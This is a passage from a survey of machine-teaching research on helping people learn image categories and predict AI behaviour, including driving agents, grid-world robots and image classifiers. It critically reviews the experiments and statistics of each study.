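These tests compare group averages, paired by length of teaching. The 780 workers in the insect task, in groups of 60, made up 13 groups, which fits one untaught group and four lengths for each of three teachers. If so, the insect comparison rests on four pairs, so a p-value of 0.05 is modest evidence. SetCover was also at a disadvantage because it filled the rest of a lesson with random images once it had wrongly classed the worker as having learned the target.

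### Highlighted regions and typical images

A worker who is told that a photo shows a Viceroy still has to work out which parts of the butterfly identify it. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) extended STRICT into EXPLAIN, an algorithm that displays the correct label after each answer and highlights the parts of the image that support it. The highlights come from a neural network they trained on the same categories.

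Some highlights are easier to understand than others. EXPLAIN estimates how easy a highlight is to understand from its entropy, which is low if the highlighting covers definite regions and high if much of the image is faintly colored. It favors images whose highlights have low entropy. It also favors typical images, whose features are on average close to those of other images in the same category. Mac Aodha and colleagues added the typicality criterion because STRICT tended to select outliers, which can contradict many wrong rules but may be poor examples of the category.

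Both preferences enter the formula as additional factors:

P(h | T) ∝ P(h) · ∏ P(y | h, x) · ∏ E(e)·D(x)

T is the teaching set, including the highlights. The first product is the same as in STRICT and covers only the images that h gets wrong. The second covers every image in T. E(e) is smaller for a clearer highlight e, and D(x) is smaller for a more typical image x.

Mac Aodha and colleagues meant E(e) to represent a learner who gives up wrong rules more readily after a clear explanation. But E and D have the same value for every rule, so they cancel out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and in this formula the modeled learner believes the same things whether a highlight is clear or confusing. E and D still affect which images the teacher picks, because the greedy step uses unscaled weights.

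The experiment used three sets of images. The first had 2,224 photos of five butterfly species, of which the Monarch, Viceroy and Queen are easy to confuse. The second had 1,125 retinal scans that were normal or showed one of two conditions, and the third had 717 handwritten samples of three Chinese characters. Because there were more than two categories, EXPLAIN tracked the learner's beliefs about each one separately. The candidate rules were 100 linear classifiers based on the neural network's features.

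About 40 Mechanical Turk workers took part for each combination of images and teaching method. They saw 20 teaching images one at a time, chose a category for each, and received feedback. For groups given explanations, each teaching image alternated between plain and highlighted versions every half second. Everyone then sorted 20 random test images without feedback or highlights. The table gives the percentage correct.

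| Images | Random, labels only | Random, with highlights | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retina scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

On the retina scans, choosing images and highlighting them each helped, and workers did best when the two were combined. The highlights were especially good here because the scans were well aligned and had no distracting background. On butterflies, the four methods were within about three points of each other, and STRICT did no better than random images. In a later experiment with the same butterflies, individual scores had a standard deviation of 18 points after teaching with random images. With that much variation, two groups of 40 could easily differ by four points by chance.

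On Chinese characters, EXPLAIN came last, slightly below random images without highlights. Random images with highlights gave the best result, so the highlights probably did not cause EXPLAIN's poor result. Mac Aodha and colleagues point to the fourth teaching image, a difficult sample that showed the same character as the third but looked very different. Most workers got it wrong, and they were later worse at recognizing the character for "grass". Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw this same sequence, while each worker in the random groups saw a different one.

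The algorithm had measured similarity using the neural network's features. To replace these, Mac Aodha and colleagues asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance and built new features from the groups. They also inspected all 717 highlights by hand and marked 589 as good, so that the algorithm would avoid the others. They then taught 81 new workers, and accuracy with EXPLAIN rose from 46.4 to 65.4 percent. STRICT, with the new features, rose from 51.9 to 53.1 percent.

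A better match with how people see the characters may explain the recovery, but the second experiment changed the features and the highlight scores together. STRICT ignores highlights and barely improved, which suggests that the new features alone were not enough. Mac Aodha and colleagues made these changes after seeing where the method failed, so the result would be more convincing if it held for other characters.

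### Limited or near-optimal students

Other teaching methods assume further limits on how people learn. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) assumes that a learner's memories of the examples decay exponentially, and reports good results with simulated learners and real online workers. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) starts from the view that humans, unlike computers, are not optimal learners, and introduces a teacher that adapts to each student's answers.

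Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching*, took the opposite position and built MaxGrad, an algorithm for a student who makes the best possible use of the examples. Wang (2022), in *Scaling up Recognition in Expert Domains with Crowd-source Annotations*, argues that a learner who can only switch between a fixed list of rules is a poor model of people, who learn well in many settings and usually keep up with machine learning programs when examples are few. Wang adds that online workers choose their tasks freely and have their performance rated, so it is reasonable to expect real effort from them.

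MaxGrad's student always adopts the rule f that has the lowest total loss on the images seen so far:

minimize over f: Σ φ(y·f(x))

When the rule gets an image right, y·f(x) is positive and grows with the rule's confidence. The loss φ is a function that gets smaller as this value rises, such as φ(v) = e^(−v).

A student like this would learn the right rule from any teacher who kept adding new images, because it would eventually see the whole collection. The choice of images only affects how quickly it learns. Ideally, each lesson would move the student's rule in the same direction as studying the entire collection would. The student has already minimized its loss on the images it has seen, so only unseen images would still move its rule. The size of φ′(y·f(x)), the slope of the loss, measures how strongly each unseen image would do so. MaxGrad shows the image for which this slope is steepest.

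With the exponential loss, an image that the student gets wrong by a score of 1 has about seven times as much effect on the student as one it gets right by the same score. MaxGrad therefore always picks the image that the current student gets most badly wrong. The student is a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It retrains on the whole teaching set after each new image.

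STRICT begins with easy images, while MaxGrad looks for the hardest one at every step. Wang compared MaxGrad with random selection on the butterflies and Chinese characters from the EXPLAIN study, again with 20 teaching and 20 test images. With MaxGrad, accuracy was 80.3 percent on butterflies and 81.9 percent on characters, compared with 63.2 and 51.5 percent with random selection.

Wang took the results for STRICT and EXPLAIN from Mac Aodha and colleagues instead of retesting those methods on people. But the random groups in the two studies scored within five points of each other, so the workers and procedures were probably comparable. MaxGrad beat EXPLAIN's best results by 12 points on butterflies and 16 on characters, so it very likely chose better images for these tasks.

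It is much less clear whether this was because people are near-optimal students. EXPLAIN's network had trained on the categories workers were about to learn, which Wang likens to assuming the student is already an expert. MaxGrad's network had only general training, so the two methods used different image features as well as assuming different kinds of student.

Wang also tested three versions of an earlier method, whose simulated student updates its rule from only the latest example. Workers taught with these versions averaged 70 to 76 percent on butterflies and about 64 percent on characters. MaxGrad beat the best version by 4 points on butterflies, where individual scores had standard deviations of 18 to 20 points, and by 17 points on characters. This favors simulating a student that learns from the whole teaching set, but only the gap on characters is large enough to be strong evidence.

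Wang argues that the workers confirm the assumption of an optimal student because they scored higher on the test than the simulated student. But people can outscore a network just because they are better at recognizing wing patterns or handwriting. A student is optimal if it fits the examples it has seen as well as possible, and the experiment tested workers only on new images. Showing them the 20 teaching images again and counting their mistakes would test the assumption more directly.

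Some of the evidence for treating students as limited comes from Singla and colleagues, who compared a teacher for noisy learners with SetCover, a teacher for perfect learners, using the same images and candidate rules. This comparison is cleaner than Wang's, although SetCover's use of random images weakens it. SetCover assumes a consistent learner, whereas MaxGrad assumes a student who always settles on the rule with the lowest loss.

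Patil and colleagues' results with lines are harder to reconcile with an optimal student. A student who minimized a loss on the Clump-Near examples, which lay at equal distances on either side of the boundary, would have put the boundary in the right place, but people did worse with those examples than with random ones.

Each side could be right about the material it studied. Lines near a boundary look alike, so showing more of them adds little. With photographs, the image that the current student gets most wrong is often unlike any already in the lesson. MaxGrad may therefore work partly because it shows people varied images. Variety also helped in the rock experiments of Nosofsky and colleagues, and people would not have to be optimal learners to benefit from it.

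Wang and Vasconcelos later added explanations to MaxGrad in *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*. If a worker mistakes a Viceroy for a Monarch, the new version shows both butterflies and circles the regions that distinguish them. Workers scored 84.1 percent on butterflies and 84.6 percent on characters, gains of about four and three points. Wang and Vasconcelos call the improvement significant, but individual scores had a standard deviation of at least 18 points, so it would take several hundred workers to be confident of gains this small.

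They also looked at which species workers confused. After teaching, workers who misidentified a given butterfly mostly chose the same wrong species. This is what we would expect if people hold a definite but mistaken rule, as STRICT assumes. But an optimal student who had seen too few examples could make the same mistakes.

### From categories to an AI's behavior

All these workers learned the true categories of the images, not how an AI would label them. EXPLAIN's highlights came from a neural network, but even they marked the evidence for the correct label, even if the network would have predicted a different one.

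A teacher could use STRICT to teach people about an AI by replacing the correct labels with the AI's own labels, or with a record of where the AI was right and wrong. The update formula and the greedy steps would stay the same. The teacher could also ask some users to predict the AI's behavior and infer their rules from the answers. Those rules could then be used to choose examples for everyone else, as Singla and colleagues did with butterflies. Highlights would have to show what led to the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

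Both STRICT and EXPLAIN remove images that the target rule gets wrong, because the theory requires a rule that fits the whole collection. This may do little harm if the removed images are a few odd-looking butterflies, but it would cause trouble when teaching people how an AI behaves. Suppose an AI fails on dark pictures and also, for no visible reason, on a few bright ones. If the target rule is "it fails on dark pictures", both methods delete the bright failures before teaching begins, and users may conclude that the AI is always right about bright pictures.

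EXPLAIN's preference for typical images could hide rare failures in a similar way. But EXPLAIN measures how typical an image is within its own category. If the AI's failures form their own category, a failure counts as typical when it resembles other failures, even if it looks nothing like most images.

The Chinese characters suggest another difficulty, which arises when an AI's failures are grouped by its internal features, a natural choice because its answers depend on them. If users can't see what the pictures in a group have in common, they won't recognize the next picture that belongs to it.

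## Showing what a self-driving car or other agent values

A self-driving car's behavior depends on the traffic around it, unlike a butterfly's label, which is the same in every photograph. The car may cut in front of another car on one trip and merge behind one on the next because the gap is smaller. To predict what it will do in traffic they haven't seen, passengers have to work out how it trades off speed against safety.

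An agent like this scores its options with a formula called a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the agent's choices. Robots can use IRL to learn what people want. A machine teacher instead starts with the agent's reward function and picks behavior from which a learner can infer it.

According to *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Cakmak and Lopes presented the first method for teaching a learner of this kind, and Brown and Niekum later introduced a more efficient one. Both methods assume the teacher knows how the learner reasons. Huang and colleagues doubted that a model built for machines would fit people, who can't measure a car's route exactly or tell a perfect route from a very slightly worse one.

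### What a single maneuver rules out

In the driving simulation of Huang and colleagues, the score of a route ξ is a weighted sum of five features:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θ₅φ₅(ξ)

The features φ measure how close the car comes to another car, how hard it accelerates or brakes, how far it departs from its initial speed, how much it turns, and how far it is from its goal. All five are penalized, so their weights θ are negative. The modeled passenger has to infer these weights.

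For example, suppose a simpler car with two features has to move into the right lane. It loses one point for each second of delay and w points for each unit of closeness to another car. The passenger thinks w is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the right lane is empty, the car moves over immediately whatever the value of w, so the passenger can't rule out any of the four values by watching it.

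Now suppose another car is in the right lane. Merging in front of it causes no delay but one unit of closeness, for a penalty of w points. Merging behind it takes two seconds longer and causes 0.2 units of closeness, for a penalty of 2 + 0.2w points. Merging in front has the lower penalty only if w is below 2.5, so when the self-driving car does this, the passenger can rule out the cautious weights, 3 and 4.

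In tighter traffic, where merging in front causes 1.8 units of closeness, only a car with w = 1 would still cut in. One example of this maneuver is therefore a complete teaching set for a perfect reasoner, who can infer that w = 1 and predict that the car will brake and merge behind whenever merging in front would cause more than 2.2 units of closeness.

### Six ways to be inexact

Huang and colleagues model the passenger as a Bayesian learner:

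P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ)

P(θ) is the prior probability of a set of weights θ, and P(ξ | θ) is the probability the passenger would assign to route ξ if the car had those weights. For an exact learner, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if no other route would score higher under θ, and 0 otherwise.

The exact learner detects any departure from the best route, however small. The teacher found a traffic situation in which every other candidate set of weights would have produced a different route, so a single example was enough to rule them all out. A person would have to notice those differences, some of which may be slight, to learn as much from the same example.

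To represent less precise learners, Huang and colleagues used the distance d between the observed route and the route that the car would have taken with the weights θ. They varied two things. The first was how a large distance affects the learner's belief:

Deterministic: P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

Probabilistic: P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

A deterministic learner drops a set of weights if the distance exceeds the tolerance τ. A probabilistic learner keeps every set of weights but assigns a set lower probability as the distance grows, at a rate set by λ. The learners also differed in how they measure distance.

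| Distance | How to compute d | What the learner finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Score of the best route under θ, minus the score of the observed route under θ | Telling a good route from the best one |
| Euclidean | Average distance between the car's states on the two routes, moment by moment | Telling apart routes that look alike |
| Strategy | 0 if both routes follow the same strategy, such as merging behind, and infinite if not | Seeing any difference within a strategy |

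In the example with two features, a car with w = 3 would lose 3 points by cutting in and 2.6 by merging behind, so the reward distance is 0.4. For w = 4, the distance is 1.2. After seeing the car cut in, a deterministic learner with a tolerance of 0.5 rules out only w = 4. A probabilistic learner with λ = 1 keeps both values, but multiplies the probability of w = 3 by 0.67 and that of w = 4 by 0.30 before rescaling. A learner who goes by strategy rules out both values, because a car with either one would have merged behind.

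When the distance is always zero or infinite, the deterministic and probabilistic learners are the same, so the two-by-three design gives five different approximate models rather than six. The exact learner is the special case that uses a reward distance with a tolerance of zero.

Huang and colleagues chose the values of τ and λ that made the teacher show the most distinct examples while still increasing the learner's belief in the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. They did not fit these values to data from people, whereas Patil and colleagues fit their memory model to such data.

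### What people learned about the car

The simulation had 21,216 traffic situations on a three-lane highway with one other car. In merging situations, the self-driving car could enter the right lane in front of the other car or behind it. If the other car was ahead, the self-driving car could stay behind or pass. If the other car was tailgating, it could change lanes or speed up. In the rest, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other car. With the true weights, the self-driving car drove fairly boldly near other cars.

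The teacher used greedy selection to choose up to ten examples for each learner model. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data of the 161 who could say afterward what the car's possible goals had been. Each participant watched the examples for one of the six models. In each of six new situations, they then picked the route that best matched the car's driving style from four options, two per strategy. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as a positive score if they were right and a negative one if they were wrong.

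The best approximate model, which combined the deterministic effect with Euclidean distance, led to significantly higher scores than the exact model (p = 0.025). The other approximate models did about as well as the exact one. But Huang and colleagues chose this model out of five after seeing the results, and a strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Among the approximate models, the choice of distance had a marginal effect (p = 0.07), with reward distance doing worst, and whether the learner was deterministic or probabilistic made no significant difference.

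If people judge routes by their appearance more than by their score, Euclidean distance should work best. It also separates routes that the strategy distance treats as the same. For example, a car that almost touches another as it merges behind it looks very different from one that leaves plenty of room.

Participants who saw more examples did not generally do better (the correlation between the number of examples and performance was 0.03), so the exact model's single example was probably not a handicap.

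To test whether choosing the examples helped, Huang and colleagues showed another group eight random situations, like those a passenger might see by riding along. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one whose informativeness to the exact learner was the median. People taught with the best approximate model did better than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). People shown the exact model's example appeared to do worse than those shown the random ones.

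### Why one maneuver was not enough

Participants tended to do well on a test if they had seen the car use the same strategy during training. If they had seen only the opposite strategy in that kind of traffic, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who watched the car cut in seemed to think it would always cut in.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the training examples of the strategy that each test called for. If there were none, they counted each example of the opposite strategy as −1. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with the participants' scores.

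Huang and colleagues then changed the teacher. It still chose examples as before, but once more examples no longer helped the modeled learner much, it added examples of any strategies still missing. They tested this teacher on one new group of participants and random examples covering every strategy on another. After exclusions, the two groups had 53 people in total, and the researchers compared them with the earlier groups.

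The best approximate model with coverage of all strategies did best and significantly outperformed the original random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples with coverage did not (p = 0.159), and neither did the learner model without coverage. The evidence for combining the two is also thin, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of coverage, with an F statistic of 1.82, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic.

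The earlier pattern is more informative about how people extrapolate. A learner who has inferred the weights doesn't need to see both strategies. In the two-feature example, someone who knows that w = 1 can calculate when the car will switch from cutting in to merging behind. Huang and colleagues' participants did not seem to make this kind of calculation reliably.

Participants may have copied what they saw, associating each kind of situation with a maneuver. They may also have inferred a reward function that included features missing from the model. Or they may have first decided which strategy the car would use and only then imagined the details of the route. Huang and colleagues raise all three explanations, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

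### Copying actions or inferring goals

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares a learner who copies actions with one who infers goals. The first, an imitation learner, predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in similar situations, without needing to know what the agent is trying to achieve. The second infers weights using a form of IRL that does the same calculation as Huang and colleagues' probabilistic model with reward distance.

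The two learners need different examples. For the copier, the teacher picked individual situations, adding at each step the one that most reduced the copier's mistakes on the remaining situations. For the goal inferrer, it picked short sequences of actions that together ruled out as many wrong weights as possible.

Lage and colleagues tested people on two tasks. In one, a program decided whether to give each of two drugs to a simulated HIV patient, based on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the medical terms so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about HIV. In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of 81 tiles in five colors, each worth a different number of points.

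The 147 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, each saw one set of examples for one task. The examples stayed on the screen while they predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. Lage and colleagues had chosen examples and test questions that clearly separated the two simulated learners. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Simulated copier | Simulated goal inferrer | People |
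|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67 | 33 | 45 |
| HIV treatment | Inferring goals | 33 | 78 | 33 |
| Colored grid | Copying | 78 | 22 | 38 |
| Colored grid | Inferring goals | 11 | 100 | 37 |

In the simulations, examples chosen for the wrong learner were nearly useless. Random guessing would get 25 percent on the HIV task and 20 percent on the grid.

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with examples chosen for copying (p < 0.001). When asked how they had made their predictions, 78 percent described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described inferring a goal. However, the copying examples were 12 separate situations, while the others were four sequences of three steps each. Successive blood tests probably resemble each other, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing more varied cases.

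On the grid, people did equally well whichever set of examples they saw. Of these people, 27 percent described inferring goals, 15 percent described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who inferred goals got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for those who copied. But even the people who inferred goals did equally well with either set, although the simulated goal inferrer got 100 percent right with one and 22 percent with the other.

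One reason may be that people considered different rules than the model did. Lage and colleagues had told participants that the agent went only by the color of the tiles, yet some thought it was heading for the center of the screen. Such beliefs could explain why people did worse than the simulated learners when given the right examples and better when given the wrong ones.

The effects of an action are also harder to predict in the HIV task than on the grid. Few people know what a drug will do to six blood measurements, and without that knowledge they couldn't work out which drug the program will choose, even if they knew its goal. Lage and colleagues had expected people to use IRL less on the HIV task for this reason. They also suggest that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar.

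### Mud, detours and expectations

In a series of studies, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept IRL as the learner model and tried to adapt it to people. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) used small grid worlds, such as one in which a robot delivers a package. The robot gets 26 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for each action and 3 for entering mud.

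Suppose the robot takes ten actions to deliver a package, including two extra ones to avoid mud. If each action costs one point, a perfect reasoner can conclude that the delivery is worth at least 10 points and that mud costs at least 2. All the weights that would make the robot's route the best one form the demonstration's behavior equivalence class. For any alternative route, they satisfy

θ · (φ(robot's route) − φ(alternative route)) ≥ 0

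Each such inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. As with linear classifiers, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's behavior, so the teacher can treat the possible weights as points on a sphere. The smaller the area of the sphere that remains after a demonstration, the more informative the demonstration is.

The same measure can predict how hard a test question is. If many different weights lead to the correct route, a person can predict it with only a rough idea of what the robot values. In two online studies, Lee and colleagues found that people did worse and felt less confident on questions that were harder by this measure.

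Brown and Niekum's method selects the smallest set of demonstrations that excludes as many weights as possible. Lee and colleagues expected these demonstrations to be too subtle for people, so they tried adding easier ones and showing the demonstrations in order of difficulty, but this had no strong effect. They also tried removing irrelevant mud and keeping successive scenes similar so that a change in the robot's behavior would stand out, which helped people on difficult tests.

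How much a demonstration teaches depends on what the learner thinks the robot could have done instead. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) give an example in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person sees the robot take two extra actions to avoid mud and concludes that there is a penalty for crossing it. They don't know how large the penalty is, and might expect the robot to take four extra actions to avoid mud too. A good second demonstration shows the robot going straight through the mud when a detour would take four extra actions. The person now knows that the penalty is equivalent to between two and four actions.

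Standard IRL can miss the value of this second demonstration. It generates alternatives by changing one action and then following the robot's own best policy. One such alternative begins a detour and then crosses the mud anyway, which no reward function in this grid world would produce. The new method instead draws several sets of weights from the modeled learner's current beliefs, computes the route each set would lead to, and compares these routes with the robot's actual route. It picks the demonstration that most reduces the remaining area, updates the beliefs, and repeats.

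Lee and colleagues tested this method on 216 people. They told participants which features mattered in each of three grid worlds but not the weights, and replaced mud and other objects with colored shapes so that nobody could rely on what they already thought of the objects. Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen with the new method, and the other half saw ones chosen with one-action changes. Within each half, some learned about all the features at once and the others learned about them gradually. Everyone then drew the route they expected the agent to take in 18 new scenes. The table gives the percentage of these routes that were optimal.

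| Alternatives considered | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | All at once | 91 | 39 |
| One-action changes | Gradually | 88 | 35 |
| Learner's expectations | All at once | 75 | 42 |
| Learner's expectations | Gradually | 91 | 45 |

Taking the learner's expectations into account raised performance on hard tests from 37 to 44 percent (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 percent (p = 0.002). Overall, it made no significant difference. People also found demonstrations chosen this way more tiring and rewatched them more often.

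The loss on easy tests came entirely from the people who learned about all the features at once. The demonstrations they saw contradicted their expectations but didn't narrow down which feature was responsible. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. The group that learned the features gradually did best on hard tests and had no loss on easy ones, although its overall advantage was not significant.

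The learner model predicted which test questions people would find hard, although it didn't lead to much better lessons. It rated each question's difficulty by the overlap between the weights that the modeled learner still considered possible and the weights that would produce the correct route. People got 86 percent of the easy questions right, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones.

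### Testing people during the lesson

All these lessons were the same whether or not people understood them. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suspected that the 2022 lessons had moved on from the basics too quickly. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, they present a teaching system that checks what people have learned.

The teacher represents a person's beliefs by a large number of points, each standing for one possible set of weights. After a demonstration, the points that agree with it keep their probabilities relative to each other, while the others become less likely the further they are from agreeing. When the person answers a test question incorrectly, the teacher uses the answer to revise its estimate. The exact learner in the earlier studies could not do this, because it would already have discarded every belief that could explain the mistake.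 The teacher can also replace unlikely points with new ones close to the likelier ones, whereas Huang and colleagues used a fixed list of weights.

After a wrong answer, the person sees the correct route beside their own, then a simpler demonstration of the point they missed, and then another test question. If they fail again, they get more questions with feedback until they succeed.

The experiment compared three kinds of lesson among 206 participants. One group saw only demonstrations. A second group also answered test questions and saw the correct route when they were wrong. The third received the full program of extra demonstrations and questions. The median number of demonstrations and questions was the same for all three groups. Lee and colleagues measured regret, the number of points by which a person's predicted route fell short of the best one.

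Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full program. The full program reduced regret by 43 percent compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of that difference came from the harder of the two grid worlds, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group with tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others.

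This is the clearest improvement in the series, but the experiment doesn't show that the model of people's beliefs caused it. People in the full program also practiced the task later used to test them. The middle group had practice and feedback without extra demonstrations, and its average was more than two-thirds of the way to the full program's. A fairer test of the model would give another group the same amount of practice and feedback but choose the extra demonstrations at random.

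People also couldn't tell which lessons had worked, since the three groups rated their understanding of the robot similarly. In the harder grid world, those who got tests and feedback without further demonstrations found the lesson less usable than those who got no tests. Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### Letting people choose their own examples

A person who is unsure about one situation could ask what the agent would do there. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, AAMAS 2022) compares direct instruction, in which a teacher chooses the examples, with indirect instruction, in which the user chooses them.

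Their own teacher assumes that people know which features matter but may mix up how important each one is. It generates possible wrong beliefs by rearranging the agent's true weights among the features. For a rescue robot that puts out fires before picking up patients, one such belief could reverse those priorities. The teacher then plans several examples ahead instead of choosing the best one at each step.

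The 24 participants, recruited at Rice University, each learned about three simulated robots from 25 examples per robot. For one robot, they saw only examples chosen by Huang and colleagues' method. For another, they set up every situation themselves and watched what the robot did. For the third, they could set up some situations themselves and have Qian and Unhelkar's teacher choose the rest. The order of the methods varied. Afterward, participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do and ranked its objectives.

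Participants got 75 percent of the predictions right on average. They scored higher with the mixed method than with direct instruction for all three robots, and the gap was largest for a recycling robot, at 90 percent versus 68 percent. They scored about as high with self-chosen examples as with the mixed method. Overall, though, the choice of method had no statistically significant effect on their predictions (p = 0.17) or rankings (p = 0.22).

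Only eight of the 24 people used each of the three methods for any one robot, so even the 22-point gap for the recycling robot is weak evidence. The direct and mixed methods also used different algorithms to choose the teacher's examples, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of a better teacher.

Of the 24 participants, 92 percent considered it important to be able to set up their own examples, and three-quarters wanted both kinds of instruction and the freedom to choose how much of each. Qian and Unhelkar think users may know what confuses them better than the learner model can predict. But a teacher's examples could still help by showing users situations they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

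Many people found a navigation robot hardest to learn about, even though it had only 400 possible situations and the recycling robot had about 80,000. The navigation robot sometimes drove backward, which people didn't expect. So how hard it is to learn about an agent seems to depend on people's prior beliefs as well as on how complicated its task is.

### What people say when they explain their predictions

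Rithika Narayan's 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, continued the Carnegie Mellon studies and provides more direct evidence on how people reason. Narayan used the demonstrations from the 2024 study and divided 39 people into three groups. The first group predicted the robot's route in new scenes during the lesson. The second did the same and also explained their predictions in writing. The third saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the correct one.

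The incorrect routes came from mistakes that earlier participants had made on the same questions. When the most common mistakes differed in detail but seemed to share a cause, such as underestimating the penalty for mud, Narayan chose one to represent them. This method relies on people's recorded mistakes instead of a theory about what they might believe.

The type of lesson had no significant effect on scores in the final test or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant either. With 12 to 14 people in each group, and only 30 returning for the second test, the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Narayan estimates that the experiment would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

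The written explanations are more useful. Two coders sorted 363 of them and agreed moderately well. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly weighed the pros and cons of different features, as an IRL learner would. One wrote that going to a green shape, which stood for a recharging station, was not worth the extra distance. Two people mostly copied earlier demonstrations, four mostly restated the task, three mostly described how confident or confused they were, and one fit no category. The people who weighed pros and cons generally predicted the robot's behavior better than the others did. Their reasoning may have helped them, or they may have been more attentive.

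Narayan takes this as support for using IRL as the learner model. It suggests that many people think about penalties when they can see the relevant features and count the steps. But having to write an explanation may have prompted them to look for reasons. Most people described copying in Lage and colleagues' HIV task, where they couldn't easily work out what an action would lead to. Even people who reason about penalties may not do it as the model does. For example, they could correctly conclude that mud carries a high penalty and still misjudge whether avoiding it is worth three extra steps.

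## Choosing images so that people can predict a classifier

A passenger in a self-driving car can see the traffic the car responds to and usually has some idea of the car's goal. Someone who sees an image classifier label a barn as a flagpole has much less information, because the classifier relies on features that few people would think of using. Yang and colleagues chose examples for one picture at a time to help people predict the classifier's label for it, rather than trying to teach people those features.

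### A network that stands in for the person

Their method, Bayesian Teaching, starts with a learner model that gives the probability of reaching a conclusion Θ after seeing an explanation x. The teacher then picks x with probability

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) · P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) · P(x′)

P_L is the learner model, P(x) gives more weight to some explanations, such as shorter ones, and the sum is over all available explanations. If three equally long explanations would lead the modeled learner to Θ with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the teacher picks them 50, 33 and 17 percent of the time.

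Choosing explanations at random in this way can work better on average than always picking the one with the highest score. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) point out in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a teacher with an inaccurate model of the learner would consistently show poor explanations if it always picked the top-scoring one. Random choice also lets researchers check whether explanations with high scores really are better.

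In the image experiment, Θ was the label the AI had given a picture, and x was a set of four photos, two from each of two categories. The AI was ResNet-50, a neural network for classifying images, with a new final layer. This layer can estimate from as few as two photos how likely another photo is to belong with them. The AI used about 100,000 photos in 100 categories. The learner model was the same network with the same settings, but it used only the four example photos to judge the two categories.

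The teacher scored each set of examples by the probability that the learner model would agree with the AI:

score = f(d | A) / [f(d | A) + f(d | B)]

Here d is the picture whose label people have to predict, A is the pair of examples from the category the AI chose, and B is the pair from the other category. The function f measures how well the picture fits a pair of examples.

Suppose the network measured only one feature, such as how much thin vertical lines dominate a picture, and that categories differed from each other about as much as pictures within a category do. The picture has a value of 1, and the AI called it a flagpole. If the example flagpoles have values of 1 and 2 and the example barns have values of −1 and −2, the score is 82 percent. If the barns have values of −1 and 1 instead, the score drops to 59 percent. The best examples are therefore flagpoles that resemble the picture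 and barns that don't.

For any two categories there were about 100 billion possible sets of four photos. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and searched the million combinations of those pairs.

### Pixels as examples

The same approach can select parts of a picture. The teacher chooses a mask that covers some of the pixels, and a mask gets a high score if the network still gives the intended label to the pixels left visible.

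For each picture, Yang and colleagues made a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to a label. They generated 1,000 random masks, ran the masked pictures through ResNet-50, and averaged the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gave the label. Suppose there were only two masks, one showing just the weathervane on a barn and the other just the walls. If the network gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.6 with the first mask and 0.2 with the second, the weathervane gets a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, and the walls get 25 percent.

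A single best mask could be misleading. In a picture of several goldfish, uncovering one may be enough for the network to answer "goldfish", but the average of the masks marks them all. This procedure is almost identical to RISE, an existing saliency map method, so Yang and colleagues see examples and saliency maps as the same kind of teaching at different scales. In both cases, though, a neural network takes the place of the person. The map shows the pixels that lead ResNet-50 to the label, and a person may see something else in them.

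### The barn and the flagpole

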